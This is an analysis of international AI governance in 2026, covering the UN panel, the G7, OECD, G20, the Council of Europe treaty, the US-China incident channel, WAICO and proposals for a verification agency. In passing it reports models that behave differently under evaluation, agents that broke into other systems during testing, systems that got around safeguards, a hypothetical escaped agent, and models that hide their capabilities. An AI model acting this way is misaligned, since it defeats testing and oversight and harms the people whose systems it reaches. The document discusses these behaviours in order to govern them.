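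As with the Safety Report, a government's support for the Panel does not mean it accepts the findings. The General Assembly voted on the Panel's members before they had written anything.

The two assessments overlap most on the dangers of frontier AI. Both cover gaps in testing, models that behave differently under evaluation, and the evidence dilemma. Governments should not treat agreement on these points as two independent confirmations, because the assessments review much of the same research and Bengio leads or helps to lead both. If the underlying studies are wrong, both assessments could repeat the mistake.

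The Panel's agreement still adds something, because its members include experts from China, Russia, Iran and the United States, and a finding needs broad support among them. The Safety Report can be written faster and can include a warning that such a varied group would soften or leave out. If the Panel left out a risk that the Safety Report treats as serious, readers would have a reason to look more closely at the evidence. Readers must currently find such differences themselves, so a short joint note on where the two assessments disagree, and why, would make them a better check on each other.

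Having both the Safety Report and the Panel also gives some protection against losing either one. The British government could stop supporting the Safety Report, and the General Assembly could let the Panel lapse after the review of the Compact. But having both creates extra work for a limited pool of specialists, and for officials in small governments who have to read the reports from each.

### The American objection and the UN's answer

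The United States let the resolution that created the two bodies pass without a vote in August 2025, though it could have forced one. At the same meeting, it forced a vote on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

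The United States' public position hardened within a month. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to assert "centralized control" over AI (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). In New Delhi the following February, he argued that AI governance has to be local because it should serve particular people's needs, and that bureaucracy would hold back adoption (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). That month, before the vote on the Panel's members, the American representative told the General Assembly that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian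 aid.

The White House also does not want to give international organisations authority over standards that Russia and China could shape, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The same article reports that an American official saw value in coordinating on real-world harms from AI. The United States has continued to participate at a lower level. A White House adviser spoke in Geneva about adoption and economic growth, and two Americans sit on the Panel.

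Guterres said in response to the vote that the Panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity, Newsday reported. At the launch of the July report, he argued that governments and people would have less say over the outcome the further AI advanced without shared rules, according to Gokmen (2026). In Geneva, he answered the complaint about innovation by citing aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said people trust because governments hold the makers of the technology to account. He added that incompatible national rules would raise costs and protect no one.

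The American objection describes the two bodies poorly. The Panel may not prescribe policy, the Dialogue may not negotiate rules, and neither can give orders to a company. It is also not obvious that the subject falls outside the UN's core work, since the Panel suggested in its September brief that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

The objection is stronger as a prediction. WAM (2026) reported that, on the day the Panel published that brief, Guterres urged states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross capability thresholds. States would have to agree to create it and could limit its powers, but it would go well beyond a scientific panel and a yearly discussion. It would also need US cooperation far more than the existing bodies do, because inspectors would need American consent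 to examine unreleased models in the United States, while the Panel can review published research without it.

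## Limited-membership forums and the US–China channel

Governments that can't persuade all 193 UN members can turn to a smaller forum. Similar countries usually find it easier to agree, but they can't commit anyone outside the group. China doesn't belong to the G7, the OECD or the Council of Europe. The G20 includes both the US and China, the two leading AI powers, which have also been setting up a direct channel since September 2026.

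| Forum | Members | Main work on AI safety or policy | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | Hiroshima code of conduct (2023), voluntary | Member | Outside |
| OECD and Global Partnership on AI | 44 countries when they merged in 2024 | Public reports by companies on how they follow the Hiroshima code | Member | Outside |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others can join its AI treaty | Framework Convention on AI (2024), binding on parties once in force | Signed the treaty in 2024 | Outside |
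| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Carolina Principles (2026), voluntary | Member | Member |
| US–China dialogue | Two countries | Talks on risks and a channel for incidents (2026) | Member | Member |

### The G7's code of conduct

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Japan. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, they published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. Seven of the code's 11 actions are to test systems for serious dangers before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish what the systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, adopt a risk management policy, guard models against theft, and label AI-made content where technically feasible. The other four concern safety research, work on global problems such as climate change, technical standards,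 and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

The code did not require companies to disclose whether they were following it, so in 2024 the G7 turned to the OECD, a treaty organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries with a large secretariat in Paris. The OECD tested a questionnaire with a group of developers and opened the final version in February 2025. Companies answer questions in seven areas that together cover the code's 11 actions, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Companies are supposed to update their answers regularly.

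By September 2025, 20 organisations had reported. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies such as NEC and NTT, and some much smaller firms. No leading Chinese developer was among them. The reports describe procedures, such as how a company organises attacks on its own models to find weaknesses, or who must approve a release. The companies write in their own words and choose how much detail to give, so readers can compare their methods but can't determine which company's models are safer.

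The OECD does not audit the answers. A company that claimed to run tests it had skipped would be exposed mainly by a whistleblower or a leak, although consumer protection authorities in some countries can act against false public claims. In the testing game in the first section, detection is therefore unlikely and the penalty uncertain. The reports are more useful for the form game, because developers have now answered the same questions and can copy each other's better practices.

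The OECD has also opened its AI work to more countries. Canada and France launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 to bring governments and experts together on practical projects, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own AI programme and kept its name. All 44 member countries take part on an equal footing, including six outside the OECD, among them India, Brazil and Singapore. The merger ended some duplication and gave India a say in OECD work on AI, but it did not bring in China.

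### The G7 under American pressure

The United States now uses the G7 to argue against broad regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opened a meeting of the group's technology ministers in Montréal in December 2025 by urging them to remove regulatory obstacles, according to Fox News' *White House official presses allies to free AI from innovation-killing regulations*. He wanted rules for particular sectors, which each country would fit to its own priorities, rather than complete deregulation, which he said would make the public lose trust in AI. Sector rules suit a medical device or a bank's lending software better than a frontier model, which hospitals, banks and hackers may all use.

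The American ban on foreign users that overshadowed the Évian summit in June 2026 covered Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It was temporary, but it affected close allies in Europe as well as rivals, as Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* later noted. At Évian, Macron and Altman called for cooperation, and the G7 already had a code and a reporting system to build it on. But the G7 has no staff of its own, and its most powerful member opposed common rules. Macron took the subject to the separate meeting that produced the Paris Call, which only two G7 countries, France and Canada, signed that day.

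### A binding treaty without China

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, chose a treaty instead of a voluntary code. The United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members helped negotiate its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel, the EU and six smaller European states signed that day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025.

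The convention requires each state that joins it to ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The state must make them assess risks repeatedly, keep records that let people challenge decisions, and generally tell people when they are dealing with a machine. For example, if a benefits office used AI to refuse someone a disability payment, that person should be able to find out and complain. The state must also consider whether some uses need a pause or a ban. For companies acting on their own account, it can apply the same duties or choose other measures that serve the convention's aims.

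The exemptions matter more for frontier AI than the duties do:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- A state need not apply it to activities that protect national security.
- Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

OpenAI's agents broke into other systems during training and evaluation in the summer of 2026, before any release. A government could argue that the third exemption covered such tests, and a critic could answer that the exception to that exemption is meant for tests that reach other people's computers. Either way, the convention creates no international inspectors. Each party reports to a conference of all the parties and must have an independent oversight body at home.

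A signature alone does not bind a state to any of this. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and it was still not in force a year after the signing ceremony in Vilnius. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but its successor is unlikely to push for ratification. Once in effect, the treaty would have more legal force than the G7 code, but the code was the first of the two to change what companies publish.

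### The G20 changes its subject every year

The G20 has a better claim to speak for the world than the G7 because it includes China, India, Brazil, South Africa and other large economies. It also includes governments that care more about access to AI than about its most extreme risks. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, leaders treated AI as a means of development and asked for it to be "human-centered", according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. They linked it to digital infrastructure, trustworthy data and training for countries that have had little part in the digital economy. The United States did not attend the summit or join its declaration.

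The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December and shifted its focus to innovation. Before technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, a White House official said that the United States would urge members not to create new organisations to oversee AI, according to Mint's *AI rules vs innovation*. The ministers agreed by consensus on a wider statement and on the Carolina Principles, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) presented as a foundation for investment and adoption.

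The 24 points in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) cover a technology's development from research to market. Governments would fund basic research, let companies test products under relaxed rules in supervised settings, and weigh the disadvantages of adopting a technology late. They would use existing laws where they can and write new rules only to fill gaps. The principles apply to emerging technologies in general and never use the word "safety", although they refer several times to security, trust and risk.

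The published principles contain no clause against new regulatory bodies, although avoiding such bodies was the American aim and Business Standard described the principles as a call to do so. The Straits Times' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G-20 tech meeting* reported that Kratsios told the meeting countries had agreed not to write entirely new regulations for AI, but the text is less restrictive than that too. A government that thinks existing law cannot deal with an AI agent that conceals what it is doing could write a new law and still follow the principles.

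China and Russia both supported the text. This is a diplomatic achievement, since the United States and China had not endorsed the same AI summit declaration between Bletchley and New Delhi. But the principles are non-binding, and the ministers called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, so supporting the text committed China to nothing it would not do anyway. The ministers also wrote in the G20's *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) that consumers would decide through free competition which AI models best met their needs. Competition can punish a model that serves its buyers badly, but it does much less to stop one that serves them well and harms others, such as a model that is very good at breaking into other people's computers.

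Some people in Chapel Hill were dissatisfied with this. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the officials by video to set up safety tests for AI systems, The Straits Times reported. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, wanted governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission told Business Standard that governments needed to coordinate closely on attacks by rogue AI models, but that so many different countries found it difficult to agree on AI.

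G20 leaders are due to consider the principles in Miami in mid-December. President Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa, although membership in a standing forum is supposed to protect a country from a hostile host. The G20 has no charter or secretariat that could overrule him.

### Britain's plan for 2027

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami and will change the group's focus again. Burnham, who plans to put AI at the top of the agenda, told the UN General Assembly in September that he would seek common global principles and standards for it, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He wanted them to provide the transparency and access that governments need to prepare for risks. Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Burnham argued that governments, not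 technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI.

On 30 November Burnham gave a parliamentary committee four principles for a G20 "compact" on AI: control, transparency, independent verification of how companies develop it, and making the most of its benefits. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute had found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* dates the leaders' summit to November 2027, a month earlier than the UN envoy had suggested. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act.

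EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) calls the plan the Manchester Compact and lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among its proposed contents. Incident reporting resembles the form game and looks the most achievable of the three. Independent checks belong with the testing game and would require American and Chinese companies to give outsiders access to unreleased models, probably outsiders other than their own government.

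The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, has also asked for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. Waiting makes sense if national rules achieve little alone, but if the G20 talks fail, Britain will have lost a year and will have no law of its own to show other governments as a model.

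Burnham's precedent is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis and used it to strengthen financial regulation. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, from enikos.gr, summarises a Politico analysis of how far the comparison holds. Few people know what form the compact would take, and it will need the assent of both the United States and China. British officials therefore expect to avoid any big move in Miami and to begin with private talks. One person familiar with the discussions described an approach like a coalition of the willing, in which the countries that agree would go ahead without the rest. That could protect the compact from a veto, but it would give up the main reason for using the G20, which is that both AI powers are members.

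Brown also had the advantage that by 2009 a crisis had already hurt every large economy, and governments badly wanted a common response. AI has so far led to incidents and warnings, but no comparable crisis. Carolina-style language about filling gaps in existing law may still help Burnham, since he can present the lack of independent testing as a gap, but anyone who wants to refuse him can cite the sentence about national sovereignty.

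### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Outside these larger forums, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington in late September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Officials also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because both leaders accepted Trump's preferred name for AI.

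The channel could be valuable even if the two governments agree on nothing else. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and began attacking a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick warning, with technical details that let the Chinese company recognise and block the agent, could prevent that. The United States would gain as much as China from the warning, so the channel would not need inspectors in such a case.

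The governments have settled very little about how the incident channel would operate. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In earlier talks, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. OpenAI's breach in the summer might not have met that test, because the agents attacked companies and no state was behind them. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

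If the threshold for sending a warning is vague, officials embarrassed by an accident can tell themselves that it doesn't qualify. If nobody has agreed what a warning should contain, the other side may receive one with too little detail to act on, or may suspect it is cover for a real attack. The channel also connects only the US and Chinese governments, so a hospital in Norway that faced the same runaway agent would depend on one of them to pass the warning on.

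### What Trump and Xi want from it

Trump set limits on the arrangement as soon as the September summit ended. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and accused people who wanted it to slow down of trying to stop American progress. He said the United States led China by a year or more and that he did not want the two countries to open their AI work to each other. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

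At the White House, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. In Shenzhen two months later, he called on them to coordinate against its safety risks, according to a Xinhua report carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi's statements are more favorable to cooperation than Trump's, but they don't commit China to any particular test, limit or disclosure. One would also expect the country that is behind in AI to favor cooperation, since a joint slowdown would hurt the leading country more.

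A country can refuse to share AI technology and still share safety methods. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. For example, an American laboratory could explain how it checks whether a model will help to make a pathogen without explaining how it trained the model. The most revealing tests are harder to share, because they may show a rival what the newest models can do and where their weaknesses are.

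### Did the November exchange take place?

The two governments had promised the next exchange by November, and Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, and the Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on it, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But published accounts describe talks between the leaders, not a working session on tests or alerts, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's version. The leaders' talks may count as the promised exchange, but the published accounts don't show the detailed work that Bessent had described.

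After his return, Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a notable change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win, but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement both as covering any military decision and as covering major military actions. A ship's defences, for example, may have seconds to shoot down a missile. A rule for every decision would require a person to approve each shot, while a rule for major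 actions might let the machine fire without approval. Neither version includes a way for one military to check the other's software.

Both sides have reasons to doubt each other. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen talks, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. Bessent also argued that a technological lead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. This suspicion makes an agreement to slow development less likely, but it also increases the need for an incident channel.

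Trump nevertheless seems more willing to accept limits that he negotiates with Xi than limits from a wider group. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could stifle AI, one day before he announced the joint guardrails. Kratsios had made the same distinction in September, when he accepted dialogue with China but warned against letting it move towards global governance. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. If they agree on guardrails there, Burnham will begin his presidency with an agreement that both AI powers already accept but that the other members did not help write.

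## Treaty organisations for AI: WAICO and proposals for a global agency

The US–China dialogue has no founding treaty, and neither government has announced a permanent staff for it. China launched a much more formal body two months before Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported, and 29 states signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. WAICO's main job is to spread AI, and it has no inspectors. Finland, Norway and a growing group of other states want governments to explore a different institution that could verify how developers control the most capable models.

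### What WAICO is supposed to do

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through the agreement article by article. Under Article 2, WAICO aims to make human-centred AI available to everyone, widen cooperation without discrimination, narrow the gap between countries with AI and those without, and address AI's risks together. Article 3 limits it to civilian AI. Its tasks under that article are to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help build skills, align national strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage joint research and open-source work, and cooperate with the UN and other organisations.

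If Zambia wanted software to read chest X-rays, for example, WAICO might find a supplier in China or Brazil and arrange training for the hospital staff. It might also help members agree on how to check that such software works. But none of the tasks in Article 3 involves testing frontier models, inspecting developers or collecting reports of accidents. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that follows standards policy in China, puts capacity-building first among WAICO's three priorities, followed by the matching service and support for the UN.

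WAICO has two organs, a Council of member states and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions, elects a chair at its annual session, and can set up working groups and admit non-members as observers. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. The headquarters will be in Shanghai, but SESEC reported after the signing that WAICO was still settling its leadership.

### Votes, money and entry into force

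Two thirds of the members must be present for the Council to decide anything. It first looks for consensus. If every effort to reach it fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision. The number of votes this takes depends on how many states ratify the agreement:

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
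| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes in a WAICO of 29 members and one vote in a WAICO of three, but both fall short of two thirds, since 13 of 20 members present is 65% and one of two is 50%. One vote could be enough in the three-member WAICO if the other member present abstained and the rules did not count abstentions as votes. Magliveras is right to worry about a WAICO that small, because two governments could run it.

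He mentions no veto for China, so in principle the other members could outvote it. China's influence is more likely to come from hosting the Secretariat and paying for much of the work.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, which sorts countries into ten classes and has an extra class for the poorest. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can earn revenue from its projects. It can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's aims. A Chinese developer could therefore offer to pay for a training programme that uses its own models, and the Council would have to decide whether this would distort those aims. A member can leave with a year's notice but still owes any unpaid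 contributions.

The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November. No third state has publicly announced its ratification, so WAICO may not yet exist in law. Klerk (2026), a Russian business news site, gave 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gave the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two.

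### Who signed and who stayed out

The 29 original signatories included China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa and Serbia. None of them had formally announced that it would join until the signing, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania brought the total to 37 in early August. By November it was 38, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

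SESEC's list of the 37 has 16 countries in Asia (where it puts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. A Chinese research centre estimated that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, though China alone has more than a third of those people. The list does not include the United States, Japan, India, South Korea or any member of the EU. Membership is open to any state, but Magliveras expects that states with their own binding rules, such as the EU's, will never be interested.

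China is the only signatory with several developers near the frontier. If the members agreed on a testing standard, it could affect Chinese developers, and American ones when they sell to member countries, but it could not require pre-release testing in California.

### Competing readings of its purpose

Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to a call from the global South. Guterres attended the signing and described the organisation as a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as independent and committed to the purposes of the UN Charter. However, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that WAICO runs alongside the UN's AI talks rather than within them.

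Many Western analysts suspect that China wants to set the rules for AI. Two months before the signing, Basu (2026) argued in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that Beijing was moving on from infrastructure and technical standards to trying to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) and Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, interpreted the July events similarly.

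In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 wrote that WAICO could spread China's preference for state control over information without replacing any existing forum. It could train officials, coordinate research and agree on technical standards until that preference looked like ordinary good practice. Its members could then argue for the same approach in more influential bodies. Caster accepted that China's leadership was still largely an aspiration.

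Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, thought it might be a mistake to start from rules. In the same collection, she described WAICO as a container for China's existing work with individual countries. Xi had promised training, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system, but little was known about WAICO's funding or specific projects. Norms might spread through Chinese models instead of documents. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese open-weight model also adopts the developer's choices about what the model should refuse to do, until someone retrains it.

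Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Xi's speech contained a commercial plan for Chinese open-weight models to become the world's default because they are cheap and anyone can run them. She doubted that the developers would earn much, since it is hard to charge a high price for something customers can download.

Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some policy specialists dismissed WAICO as an exercise in optics, with no clear commitments and few African participants. The criticism about African participation is hard to reconcile with the fact that ten of the 29 original signatories are African. The criticism about commitments is fairer, because the aims and tasks in the agreement do not oblige China to deliver any particular amount of training, computing power or software.

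The agreement supports Blablová's reading more than Caster's, since most of the tasks are about development. But it also includes rules and standards, so WAICO could grow in the direction Caster fears. The matching service will be an early test. If it offers members Brazilian, French or American systems when those suit them better, it will be hard to call WAICO a sales channel. Blablová also noted studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. If WAICO helped its members test for this, it would make AI safer in many countries, but its staff would have to publish criticism of Chinese products from an office in Shanghai.

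Several of the specialists feared that WAICO would help divide the world into two camps, one around WAICO and the other around Pax Silica, a US-led group that works on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June summit. So far the camps overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, signed the WAICO agreement in July, and in September backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution that could verify safety.

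### Four models for a stronger body

China's original proposal left room for a more ambitious WAICO. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, built on the proposal to envisage an organisation with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The agreement that states signed provides for coordination on standards but does not give WAICO a role in monitoring compliance.

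In 2023, Ho and colleagues described four possible bodies, each with a different role. Two now have partial counterparts.

**An expert commission** would establish what scientists agree on about AI's opportunities and dangers. The obvious model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but that panel had decades of measurements to review, while research on frontier AI is young and AI companies own much of the evidence. The UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report already do most of this job. A treaty could give a commission secure funding and perhaps a right to information, but it might also give governments a say over the wording of its reports.

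**A governance organisation** would set standards for advanced AI, help states implement them and possibly monitor compliance. No existing body does this worldwide. Ho and colleagues drew on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets safety standards for air travel, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A standard might require a developer to test whether a model helps novices make pathogens, and to keep the model's weights secure until the results are in. The organisation would have to revise such standards much faster than aviation agencies usually do, and give states a reason to join.

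**A body for sharing access** would buy, build or license advanced AI for countries that cannot afford it. One precedent is Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and charities that helps poor countries obtain vaccines. An AI model needs more local support than a vaccine, including electricity, data and people who know how to use it, so the body would have to pay for those too. Sharing access also creates safety risks, because a model that can help one laboratory design a drug may help somebody else design a poison, and each new user could leak it. The body could offer access through its own servers and monitor them for misuse, but its members would then depend on it. WAICO partly overlaps with this role, but it carries no obligation to supply anything and has no safety conditions.

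**A joint safety project** would bring researchers together to work on AI safety with far more computing power than a university can afford. The idea is modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project in France. It would suit research that benefits everyone but that no company has enough reason to fund, such as finding out whether a model is hiding what it can do. CERN owns its accelerator, but the most capable AI models belong to companies that worry about theft. Without access to them, the project would have to study weaker systems, and the results might not apply to stronger ones. The project could also harm companies' own safety work if it hired away their safety researchers. The institutes' network has run joint tests, but it has no common laboratory.

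Combining these bodies would let a governance organisation offer access as a reward to states that meet its standards. But an expert commission is better kept separate, because governments will fight harder over a scientific finding if it automatically triggers a rule.

### Certifying regulators instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to enforce international AI standards. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for how states oversee their AI developers, and would certify the states that meet them. It would not license companies or inspect their models. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

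Aviation works partly in this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national authorities, not airlines. The United States also assesses countries against the same standards, and airlines from countries that fail cannot add new services to American airports. A government may therefore meet the standards to protect its airlines' business, even if it doesn't care much about foreign passengers.

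The testing game from the first section shows how the incentive would work. In that game, a state that tests loses 1 unit on balance. Suppose certification requires testing, and an uncertified state would lose 4 units if all its trading partners shut out its AI products, or a proportionate share of that if only some did.

1. When certified partners make up 10% of a state's trade, staying out costs it 0.4. Testing costs it 1, so it stays out.
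2. At 25%, the two costs are equal. At 50%, staying out costs 2, and the state does better by testing and getting certified.
3. Each state that joins increases the certified share of other states' trade, which may bring in the next one. The group can then grow without further persuasion, but its founders have to join for some other reason.
4. Members also have to turn away imports. If that costs each of them 0.5, every member would like the others to enforce the ban while it goes on buying. Trager and colleagues suggested making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that ignored them would lose its own certificate. Certification then costs 1.5 in all, and the share at which it starts to pay rises from 25% to 37.5%.

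The scheme is attractive to companies because their secrets stay with their domestic regulator. The international organisation also does not need to hire enough experts to examine every model. But the scheme depends on honest audits. A regulator could have excellent rules and never apply them, and auditors might hesitate to fail a powerful state.

This approach is weakest against a country whose products other states don't want to give up. Suppose a member would lose 3 units by refusing American AI, instead of 0.5. Its total loss from certification would then be 4, which is as much as a state can lose by staying out, so no state would gain by joining. States would have much more reason to join if the United States were a member. They could keep using American models, and a country outside would have trouble buying advanced chips, since companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan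 control key steps in making them.

Under its current policy, the United States might not qualify for a certificate. Tanner and colleagues explain that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or permit. A certifying body would have to either refuse a certificate to the country with the most frontier developers or accept voluntary access as oversight, which would lead other countries to question why they should do more.

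Customs officers would also find a ban hard to enforce. They can check where a car was made, but it would be harder to tell whether the factory used an AI model to design its brakes, especially if an engineer downloaded an open-weight model at home. A ban would be easiest to apply to AI services that a foreign company sells directly.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a political appeal for stronger international oversight. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. It makes three demands:

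1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
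3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The published list of 21 September had 22 names, representing 20 states and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. Two months later, on the eve of the Bridgetown summit, the UN envoy put the total at 32 states and the Commission.

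Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the Call and the WAICO agreement, so they apparently see no conflict between China's organisation and an institution with verification powers.

The first demand has a gap because companies can promise to test their models, but only governments can make testing mandatory for unwilling companies. The second demand is for common standards and more transparency from governments, but it doesn't include a law requiring tests. A signatory could therefore support the whole Call without placing new restrictions on its own developers.

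The third demand goes furthest, although it is only for states to "explore" an institution. Guterres made almost the same proposal on the same day, and the UN's advisory body had left the option of an agency open in 2024. Verification is much harder than setting standards. A meeting triggered by a capability threshold requires a definition of the threshold and somebody willing to report that a model has reached it.

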